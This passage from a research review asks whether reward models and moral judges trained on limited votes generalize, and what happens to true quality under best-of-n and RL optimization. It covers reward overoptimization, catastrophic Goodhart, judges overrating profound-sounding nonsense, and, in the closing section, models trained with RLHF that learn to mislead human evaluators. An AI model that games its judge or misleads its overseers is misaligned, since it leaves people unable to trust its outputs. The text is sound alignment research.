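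### When the prompts, the answers and the raters all change

Unrated comparisons can be new in several ways at once, such as when they involve a new value in a new context. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, such as helpfulness. The table shows their results for a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on each dataset's original labels.

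| Trained on | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

In every column, the model trained on that dataset does best, and the others fall 4 to 12 points short of it. Some of the shortfall may come from differences in how the datasets were labeled rather than from errors by the judge. Anthropic's labels come from people choosing between two answers, HelpSteer3's from several annotators who graded how much better one answer was, and UltraFeedback's from GPT-4's ratings. If the raters behind two datasets have different preferences, no single ranking can match both. A wiser-than judge trained on Americans' votes would have the same problem in a country where people have other ideas of wisdom.

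Judges can also do better on a dataset when trained on a different one. Among the datasets about avoiding harm, a Llama reward model trained on RAIL scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 89.3%. But across all the transfers, including those with Qwen models, training on a different dataset lowered scores by an average of 5.22 points.

Le and colleagues were mainly interested in weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. A small teacher model learns from the original labels and then labels further comparisons, and a larger student model learns only from the teacher's labels. This setup simulates people supervising a system more capable than they are. It is also an obvious way to fill gaps in a moral graph. A small judge would label the pairs that nobody rated, and a larger one would learn from those labels.

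The Llama student that learned from HelpSteer3 labels scored 75.7% on new HelpSteer3 comparisons, above its teacher's 74.0%, but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, not far above guessing. Le and colleagues conclude that good results on familiar data can hide a failure to transfer. But across the full results, students trained in the plain way beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 transfer tests. Learning from a teacher instead of from the original labels lowered accuracy by only 1.15 points on average, on top of the 5.22 points lost by changing datasets.

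Their proposed remedy, Representation Anchoring, starts from the idea that training on one dataset pulls a network's internal representation of an answer toward the quirks of that dataset. During training, they keep a frozen copy of the original language model and penalize the student for moving away from it:

Loss = preference loss + λ × average squared difference between the two models' internal states

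The internal states are the numbers the last layer computes for the words of each answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A light penalty (λ = 0.0001) worked best of the three tested. Anchoring raised the HelpSteer3 student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as that of the model trained on the original labels. On average, it reduced the extra accuracy lost by learning from a teacher from 1.15 points to 0.23.

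Anchoring does little to reduce the larger accuracy loss from changing datasets, and it can lower accuracy. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful with anchoring and 59.4% without. Anchoring also keeps the judge close to the original language model, so it would presumably preserve that model's leanings, such as Llama's toward agency and Gemma's toward communion, which might be a drawback in a wiser-than judge.

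### High accuracy for the wrong reason

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, had already shown that a good transfer result can be misleading. They wanted to know how well reward models would do on questions that people cannot check, which is the problem with values beyond the raters. Since nobody can measure that directly, they built 69 substitutes, each with a training set and a different kind of test set whose right answers they knew. If a judge trained on easy problems does well on hard ones, it is somewhat more likely to do well on even harder ones.

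Reward models initially appeared to do very well on comparisons unlike their training data. One trained to judge answers to Python programming tasks scored 84% on questions about US history. Another, trained on easy visual puzzles, scored 75% on much harder ones.

The researchers then wrote examples in which the answer that followed the instruction was not the one that sounded most like ordinary text. In a simplified version, the prompt is to name an animal that barks without using capitals, with a note that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often failed on these examples. Clymer and colleagues traced the failures partly to a tendency to favor text that was predictable to the underlying language model. In the history questions, the correct answer was usually the more predictable one too, so the same tendency produced high accuracy. A judge that had learned to favor abstract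 wording instead of wisdom could likewise pass an ordinary test.

Methods that look for a suitable concept inside the network, instead of retraining it in the usual way, did better on average over the 15 hardest substitutes, but their accuracy on six of them was still close to chance or below it. The reward models date from 2023, and current ones may well handle the $100 example. But a better model does not make it easier to tell apart two features that coincide.

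### Models that predict moral judgments

Reward models for chatbot answers learn about helpfulness, length and tone along with anything moral, so a model trained on moral judgments is closer to the subject. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans. For example, it classifies "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. On judgments held back from training, Delphi matched people's judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without special training.

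Delphi reached most of its final accuracy with surprisingly few examples. It scored 86.9% with 0.1% of the training data, which is at most about 1,700 judgments. That is roughly as many as the 1,500 votes that participants could cast in the moral graph trial. This is encouraging, but Delphi started from a model already trained extensively on common-sense questions, and deciding whether an act is rude is surely easier than deciding which of two good values is wiser.

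Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations that add details to a simple act. Delphi rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Whenever a detail made people's judgments more or less favorable, Delphi's judgment moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it moved by the same amount. This is the best result so far for anything like a new context, and much better than the reward models' results in RMGAP. However, the added details tend to settle the question, as saving a child does for killing a bear. A context like "when motivation is an issue" doesn't settle the choice between curiosity and discipline in the same way.

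Members of the public found failures that the held-out test had missed. The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors soon got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. Delphi rated it okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Jiang and colleagues also report failures. Delphi judged eating with the left hand normal in India, where people consider it unclean. It rejected 1.3% of statements that a group of people have a particular human right, but only 0.2% when the wording changed from "have" to "should have".

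These failures are compatible with 92.8% accuracy, because the held-out judgments came from the same sources as the training data, while the visitors were looking for mistakes. A system trained by another judge would resemble the visitors more than the held-out test, because it too would keep whatever produced a favorable verdict.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, questions whether an accuracy figure of this kind means much. The figure is informative only if the sample represents the situations that call for moral judgment, and the critique finds it unclear how anyone could determine what a representative sample needs. Delphi's data also include judgments that hardly seem moral, such as that drinking soy milk is bad for someone with a soy allergy. Unrated comparisons also have no natural population to sample from, so a judge's accuracy on them would depend on which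 pairs and contexts the testers chose. Separate figures for new pairs, new contexts and new values would therefore be more useful than one overall percentage.

More recently, An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, tried to teach models whole moral theories. They took dilemmas where human annotators had disagreed about which of two actions was better, and had Claude Sonnet 4 work out which action each of three theories would recommend: utilitarianism (based on the best outcome), deontology (based on duties) and virtue ethics (based on what kind of person one should be). They then trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model to act on each theory, using 119 dilemmas, and tested the copies on 50 others.

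An and Du's alignment score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a model favors one ethical theory over the other two. Training raised it from 0.207 to 0.964 for utilitarianism and from 0.207 to 0.657 for deontology. For virtue ethics, it started at 0.586 and training only lowered it. An and Du suggest that training was ineffective because the model already leaned toward virtue ethics, but the starting score left plenty of room to improve. The failure is a bad sign for a wiser-than judge, because virtue ethics is probably the closest of the three to what people mean by wisdom.

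The successes are also weaker evidence than they look. The test dilemmas come from the same collection as the training dilemmas, so they are better described as new examples of a familiar kind than as "out of distribution", An and Du's term. Each reported score is the model's best on those 50 dilemmas at any point in training, and the deontological model got worse after the halfway mark. The answers counted as correct are Claude's readings of three theories, so the experiment does not show how well a model would predict human votes on unfamiliar dilemmas.

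### What the language model already knows

The strongest reason for optimism is that a judge does not have to learn morality from the votes alone. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* tested how much moral judgment could be drawn out of four language models without human labels. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with random labels for a few examples. It then adds and revises labels, looking for a set where the model can easily predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other, as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" would.

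The resulting labels agreed with people at least 81% of the time for all four models, on a sample of 2,024 judgments from Delphi's data. Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on human labels. If judgments of wisdom work the same way, a fairly small number of votes might be enough to train the judge, because they would only have to point it toward distinctions it can already make.

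Accuracy varied by type of moral question. On everyday judgments of right and wrong, it rose from 65% to 86% for the smaller of two Llama models and from 67% to 96% for a Mistral model. On the utilitarian questions, those two models ended at 60%, and the larger Llama model reached 82%. These are the only questions in the test that require comparing two situations. One example is whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek was more pleasant if the little brother giggled throughout or if the game tired him out enough to nap without whining. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the difficulty of weighing outcomes. The comparison format could also be part of the problem, which would matter more for a wiser-than judge.

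The moral datasets were public before developers trained these language models, so their training data may have included some of the answers. The method also works only when the relevant concept is already prominent in the language model. The everyday sense of "wise" surely is prominent, but the moral graph's narrower sense may not be, so a judge might learn the everyday sense instead and favor cards that sound calm and reflective.

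### Where people disagree

Judges can most easily reach high agreement with people when people agree with one another. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, and 51,776 verdicts from other users. They put each dilemma to language models as many times as people had judged it, and compared how often the models and the people found the behavior acceptable.

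The models' verdicts were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the share among people by about 34 percentage points. For example, if half the people found something acceptable, a model with that error would call it acceptable in either 84% or 16% of runs. The models usually erred toward "acceptable". A panel that combined several models did slightly better, with an error of about 30 points.

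Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model that always gave the majority verdict would be off by only 0.05 where 95% of people agree, but by 0.45 where 55% do. The GPT models therefore did better on the contested dilemmas than a model that always sided with the majority, but were still far too confident in one side.

The models' explanations also covered a narrower range of values than people's did. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. A judge built on such a model may recognize the merits of a card about autonomy more easily than those of a card about, say, keeping family traditions alive.

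These figures probably understate how accurate a wiser-than judge would be. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, had been trained on a great deal of Reddit text, including this forum, which is why Russo and colleagues reworded the dilemmas. But the researchers did not train them to predict how the votes would split, which a judge would learn from training on individual votes. Even without such training, alignment improved by 64.3% when the prompts included values that people often mention on the topic. But a judge trained only on the finished edges of a moral graph would not learn how votes split on contested pairs, because those pairs do not become edges. Since its training data would contain only clear majorities, it might predict one for every comparison.

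### Whether judges that reason first do better

Some newer reward models, such as RM-R1, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This ought to suit wisdom comparisons, because a judge could spell out what discipline is for and check whether curiosity would serve the same purpose in this context before choosing. It is not yet known whether such judges would transfer better to unrated comparisons, and the evidence from outside mathematics and programming is mostly indirect.

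In RMGAP, the best judge that writes its verdict as text was a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, which ranked all four answers at once and got 69.77% of pairs right. A conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters, which outputs only a score, got 69.97%. The large model's rankings were much less stable, agreeing across all three wordings of a request in 16% of cases, compared with 58% for the small model. Neither was trained specifically to reason about which answer is better, so a model like RM-R1 could do better than both.

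Le and colleagues tested a method in which a strong model writes explanations based on principles and a weak model uses them to choose the labels. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 scored 62.9% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 54.4% for the plain student. But it scored only 58.4% on HelpSteer3, where the plain student scored 75.7%. Averaged over all the transfer tests, students trained with the explanations scored 8.05 points below a model trained on the target dataset, and plain students scored 6.37 points below it.

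The models in MoralReason also reasoned before choosing, and two of the three improved on new dilemmas. An and Du don't report a version trained without the reasoning, so its contribution is unknown. Their training gave 3 points for the right action and up to 2 more for using words typical of the moral theory. They capped the bonus so the right vocabulary could never make up for a wrong choice. But the bonus still rewarded the model for sounding like a utilitarian, whether or not the words had anything to do with how it reached its decision.

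## What happens to true quality as optimization against a judge increases?

As optimization against a judge gets stronger, true quality usually rises at first, though by less than the judge's score. In many experiments, quality then levels off or falls while the score keeps climbing. A system optimized against the judge produces its own candidates and keeps whatever scores highest, whereas in an accuracy test someone else picks the pairs the judge compares. The evidence comes from mathematics and from reward models for chatbot answers and stories, not from judges of wisdom.

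### Why a search for high scores finds errors

The simplest kind of optimization is best-of-n. A language model writes n values cards for a context, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the card with the highest score. Suppose each score is the card's true wisdom plus an error, and that wisdom and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. A card can then come top because it is wise or because the judge overrates it. Wisdom and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any gain in score is a gain in true wisdom.

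Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for normal curves:

real gain = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the error had twice the variance of wisdom, only a third of the gain would be real. The table gives the averages for equal variances.

| Cards to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's true wisdom |
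|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

This judge would pick the wiser of two random cards 75% of the time, which is within the range of the reward models Le and colleagues tested. The developer gets half the wisdom that the scores indicate, but more searching never lowers true quality, so any fall must have another cause.

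One possible explanation is that a judge's errors are larger in some parts of the score range than in others. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n depends mainly on the very top of the range. With 64 candidates, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, which an accuracy test on random pairs rarely samples. Suppose a judge wildly overrates one card in 10,000 because of some turn of phrase. It could pass any ordinary test, but the chance that a batch contains such a card rises from 0.1% with 10 cards to 10% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000.

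After each round of scoring, reinforcement learning adjusts the writing system to make high-scoring wordings more likely, and the next round starts from the adjusted system. Over many rounds, the cards can become very different from any that voters saw. As that happens, the votes give the judge less guidance, but training still favors whatever the judge overrates.

### How researchers measure the pressure

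To compare weak and strong optimization, researchers usually measure how far the optimized system has moved from its starting point. The standard measure is KL divergence. If the original system produces text x with probability Q(x) and the optimized system produces it with probability P(x), then

KL = the sum over all texts of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

KL is measured in nats here because the logarithm is natural. A system that has not changed has a KL of 0. If a system used to write about curiosity 1% of the time and now always does, with the same kinds of curiosity card as before, its KL is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

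For best-of-n there is an exact formula. Rank all the cards the system could write by score, and let u be a card's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The original system produces every position equally often. A card at position u wins if the other n − 1 candidates all rank below it, so best-of-n produces that position n × u^(n−1) times as often as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives

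KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model is 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 8.2 for 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds only about 2.3 nats, so best-of-n can't easily optimize very strongly against the judge.

Developers often limit or penalize KL divergence during reinforcement learning. They hope that a system close to its starting point will keep producing texts that the judge can assess reliably.

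### Errors that can cancel the whole gain

That hope fails for some kinds of error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. For example, if the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, errors above 1,000 affect one card in a billion.

If a system writes 99% of its cards as before and draws the other 1% from those one-in-a-billion cards, its average score rises by about 15 points. The KL divergence from its original behavior is only 0.15 nats, roughly a tenth of that for best-of-10. If it instead draws just 0.01% of its cards from those with errors above 100,000, the average score rises by about the same amount, but the KL divergence is only 0.002 nats. True wisdom doesn't improve in either case, because nearly all the cards are the same as before and the overrated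 ones are no wiser than average.

Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed error, for any target score and any KL limit, some system meets both without being any better than the original. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. With normally distributed error, drawing 1% of cards from those with errors above 1,000 would produce a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats, so a KL limit would rule it out.

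The theorem shows that such a system exists, but training might not find it. Best-of-n can't search for extreme errors directly. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a somewhat milder family of heavy-tailed scores, the average score under best-of-n can grow only as a power of log n. The gain in true quality can still disappear. Gui and colleagues prove that if quality has an upper limit and the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, the winner of best-of-n ends up no better than a random candidate. This happens because a huge error is a more likely explanation than high quality for an extreme enough score.

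In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality rose and then fell when the error had very heavy tails. When the tails were milder but still heavy, quality kept rising, although the same proof implies that it must eventually fall. So quality that is still rising doesn't guarantee that more optimization would be safe.

Current reward models show little sign of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined scores from two open models and found them mostly close to normal. They also searched for word sequences with exceptionally high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence, a very small gain for that much divergence. Zhang and colleagues also note that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But Kwa and colleagues tested models of at most seven billion parameters, and no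 search can cover every possible text.

A more plausible danger is that the size of the error depends on how good the item is. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, a judge scores very wise and very unwise cards perfectly, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 on cards within one standard deviation of average. Only about one card in a billion scores 6 by being six standard deviations wiser than average, while about one in 740 exactly average cards reaches that score through an error of three standard deviations. Hard selection therefore returns middling cards almost every time, and the real gain never rises much above one standard deviation.

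Gui and colleagues show that if a judge's errors are normally distributed and vary most on the worst items, best-of-n can end up with lower true quality than random choice. In one of their simulations where best-of-n failed, the judge ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for roughly when things go wrong. Let the scores of right answers have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at around

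n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

This can be applied to cards that are simply wise or unwise. If wise cards average 1.5 points with a standard deviation of 1, and unwise cards average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the judge prefers the wise card in 80% of mixed pairs, and n* is about 90. If the standard deviation for unwise cards is 1.25 instead, the judge prefers the wise card in 83% of mixed pairs, and n* is about 66 million. The formula is a rough approximation, but it shows how two judges with nearly equal accuracy could withstand very different amounts of optimization.

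### The rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' experiment

Measuring true quality with people would require a huge number of ratings at every level of optimization. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with six billion parameters, labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a chatbot against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

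The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score followed one curve in d, the square root of KL, for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning, each with its own values of α and β. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Slope is zero when | α − 2βd = 0 | α − β log d − β = 0 |
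| Position of the peak | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain is gone at | d = α/β, twice the peak's d | d = e^(α/β), 2.7 times the peak's d |

The α term sets how fast quality rises at first, and the β term sets how strongly the damage builds up. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, quality peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 candidates, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion candidates, so in practice a developer would run out of money long before then. Cost does not limit reinforcement learning in this way.

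Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to damage it, so KL values aren't directly comparable between the two methods.

Independent normal error can't explain the fall, because under that assumption quality never stops rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that errors related to true quality caused the fall, because reward models look light-tailed.

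Larger proxies were more robust, with β shrinking steadily as proxy size increased. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training the proxies on the same comparisons four times did not help. Using a larger chatbot made little difference to where quality peaked.

The moral graph trial's 1,500 votes would fall below that threshold. The threshold may not carry over to current models, though, since Delphi reached most of its final accuracy with fewer examples.

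### What newer judges do

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar experiment on creative writing, which, like wisdom, has no answer key. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on stories posted to Reddit. The proxies were judges that wrote their verdicts as text, some after reasoning and others without it. During training, a model repeatedly wrote two stories, a judge picked one, and the model learned to write more like the winner.

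The researchers had the gold model compare stories from different stages of training and converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. When the story writer learned from a trained four-billion-parameter reasoning judge, its rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the gold model would choose the earlier version's story about 85% of the time. The trained judge had agreed with the gold model on 83% of pairs, and the untrained version of the same judge on only 60%. Yet the writer that learned from the untrained judge was rated 542 when the other had fallen to 501.

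The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Raychev and colleagues also compared one reasoning judge at different stages of its training. The judge trained a better writer when it was 79.2% accurate than later, when it was 82.3% accurate. So a developer who picks a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test may pick the wrong one. Reasoning itself may not have caused the lower peaks, because the two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods.

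Results are much better under milder optimization pressure. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics, programming and science questions, with 32 candidate answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the eighth of the answers that the reward model scored highest was better than average. The six exceptions were all in programming. One of those models did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by 32. Three others did worse than random choice even with two candidates, and ended between 7.6 and 17.1 points down.

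In this data, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures almost as well as a special check on the top of the score range. This partly answers the worry that accuracy doesn't predict robustness. But choosing the best of 32 applies only 2.5 nats of optimization pressure, and answers that can be checked are very different from wise values.

### How much gain a number of votes can support

If a judge learns from few votes, there should be a point where further optimization is useless. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out where it lies. They imagine a large set of items whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal curve with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons between items and a KL limit of K. However the developer uses the comparisons, the average gain over random choice can't exceed

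σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here p is the share of items that suit a given prompt. The most favorable case is p = 1, where every item suits every prompt.

The K part holds because a system that has barely moved can't have improved much. The M part comes from counting items. M comparisons involve at most 2M items and give no information about the others, so choosing one of the others gives average quality. At best, the developer finds the best of the 2M items, and the best of many draws from a normal curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

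| Comparisons (M) | Largest possible gain, in standard deviations | KL beyond which the limit stops rising | Best-of-n with that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 5.3 nats | n ≈ 545 |
| 1,500 | 4.0 | 8.0 nats | n ≈ 8,200 |
| 300,000 | 5.2 | 13.3 nats | n ≈ 1.6 million |

Increasing the number of comparisons 3,000-fold raises the limit by less than 60%. For the moral graph, counting values instead of comparisons gives a slightly lower limit of 3.0 standard deviations, because its 100 edges join at most 85 values.

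The most important assumption here is that the cards' qualities are independent. If they are, a judge that learns curiosity is wiser than discipline learns nothing about any third card. The limit therefore describes a judge that remembers which cards won but can't generalize, and a wiser-than judge is useful only if it generalizes. If a judge could learn from 100 votes exactly what makes a card wise, it could search a million new cards and find one about 4.9 standard deviations above average, well past the limit of 3.3.

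A real judge could also fall far short of the limit. In the theory, the ideal judge gives every unrated item an average score, so optimization doesn't favor an unrated item over a rated one known to be good. A real network gives unrated items varying scores, and optimization picks the highest-scoring ones whether or not they are good.

Aouad and colleagues tested their law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They had the gold model pick the better answer in each of up to 300,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and trained versions of each proxy on different amounts of this data. They then had each proxy pick from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached with any number of answers.

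For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fitted the growth in peak gain best (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). Log M was close behind at 0.990, while √M reached only 0.803 and M only 0.571. √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies. When the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the fits dropped to about 0.95 or 0.96, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The gain almost certainly grows slowly, but the exact formula is less certain because each fit rests on only ten trained models.

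None of the test prompts had appeared in training, so the proxies were scoring answers to prompts that nobody had rated. The law described the results well even though its central assumption was false, and the theory doesn't explain why. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the growth may therefore come from covering more prompts rather than having more comparisons. The equivalent for a moral graph would be adding contexts along with votes.

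If wiser-than judges follow the same pattern, collecting ten times as many votes would bring a modest improvement. It would also justify only slightly more optimization, because the useful amount of KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of votes.

### The gold model is also a learned judge

In all these experiments with gold models, "true quality" means the score from another reward model. Gao and colleagues include an example where that score is plainly wrong. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 sampling selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55, so the extra search counted as an improvement.

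A result can also disappear when a different judge evaluates the outputs. Raychev and colleagues used a different, much larger judge to compare the best stories from writers trained with verdict-only and reasoning judges. It chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which shows no clear preference. Their gold model was a verdict-only judge from the same Qwen family as the proxies, so some of the original advantage may reflect preferences the gold model shared with the proxies.

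A rising gold score is hard to trust if the proxy and the gold model share errors. If both overrate abstract wording, for example, optimization can fill the cards with it and the gold score will rise. A falling gold score is more informative because it shows that the two models disagree about the optimized cards, though the gold model could be the one that is wrong.

There is no gold model for wisdom. A developer could train the largest available model on people's votes, but it would learn from the same GPT-4 stories and selection of pairs as the judge it was supposed to check. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. For a wiser-than judge, that would include every case where voters approved of a good story about a value that was not wiser.

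## Does hard optimization produce wisdom or only what the judge mistakes for it?

Experiments with gold models show that optimization can go too far, but they reveal little about what the optimized texts are like. A system that trains against a wiser-than judge could learn to write wiser values, but it could also learn to produce artifacts, which are features that raise the judge's score without making a value wiser. The evidence for artifacts is stronger, partly because researchers can identify them more easily than real gains. All of the evidence comes from people and models that rated how profound, well written, correct or helpful a text was, and none from a judge trained on wisdom votes.

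### Sentences that only sound profound

An obvious risk is that a judge of wisdom will reward language that merely sounds wise. In 2015 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked 198 people to rate the profundity of sentences that combine impressive words at random in a grammatical order, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." On a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), the nonsense averaged 2.56, below motivational sentences but above mundane ones.

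A judge trained on comparisons learns from the order of these ratings. If the same people had voted on pairs, they would probably have picked the nonsense over the mundane sentences more often than not, and the judge would have learned to rank it higher. Profundity is not the same as wisdom, and the mundane sentences weren't meant to show either, but a plain instruction on a values card, such as to notice whether someone asked for advice, can look mundane beside talk of a "deeper unfolding of growth".

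In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and five other models rate the sentences. GPT-4 rated the nonsense 3.70 on average. Memory of the original study can't explain this, because newly generated nonsense got similar ratings. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no difference. Including one or three examples in the prompt lowered GPT-4's ratings of nonsense to the human level without changing its ratings of the other sentences.

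The gap between 3.70 and 2.56 might not matter for a judge that compares values. GPT-4 overrated all three kinds of sentence by about the same amount, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the Bradley-Terry model's predictions. GPT-4 also ranked the three kinds in the same order as people did. Within each kind, though, its ratings predicted people's ratings only weakly. A one-point difference in GPT-4's rating went with a difference of only 0.15 points in theirs.

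Most of the smaller models would make worse judges. Two of them overrated only the nonsense, and Llama-2 overrated it more than the other sentences, so a judge built on one of these models would rank nonsense too high from the start. The version of Llama-2 that Meta trained on human feedback also gave higher ratings than the version without that training. Herrera-Berg and colleagues suggest that such training may make models more credulous.

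Newer models have similar weaknesses. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report from March 2026, describes tests by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at LMU Munich. Heilig asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality. The first text described a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. Heilig then added bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon until hardly any meaning was left. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. One passage they rated highly included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

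For a wiser-than judge, this result is more worrying than GPT-4's 3.70, because here the nonsense scored above plainer text. Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower the models' evaluation of it. A wiser-than judge with this weakness might misjudge a sensible card because of one ornate phrase.

Literary quality is a different standard from wisdom, however, and some readers admire obscure prose. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, told AFP it was unclear that people are so different from the models. It's also uncertain how easily developers could remove the weakness. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, the models began to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment". Heilig suspected that OpenAI had trained them to recognize those phrases, but such training would do little about nonsense that is worded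 differently.

A developer can't rely on the judge's explanations to find the problem. *What is Good?* (2026), a study of how a language model rates literature, reports that the model praised vocabulary in its reasoning but gave the same scores after the researchers simplified the vocabulary. A wiser-than judge could likewise praise a card's insight while its score depended on something else.

A few examples worked with GPT-4, which is a reason for optimism, since a wiser-than judge would learn from hundreds of votes. But the votes would help only if they included pairs in which voters rejected empty language. The moral graph trial probably produced few such pairs because its chatbot steered participants away from slogans, so developers would have to add them.

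### What training does with a judge's weaknesses

These studies show that judges can overrate bad text, but not whether training exploits that weakness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined this question with two seven-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Answers to both tasks can be checked, so the researchers could compare what people believed with what was true.

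They trained the first model separately against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of answers to the same kind of question, and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how the human evaluators checked programs. For each task, people then judged 250 answers from before training and 250 from after, without knowing which were which.

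| Task and source of reward | Rise in share of answers people approved | People's error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
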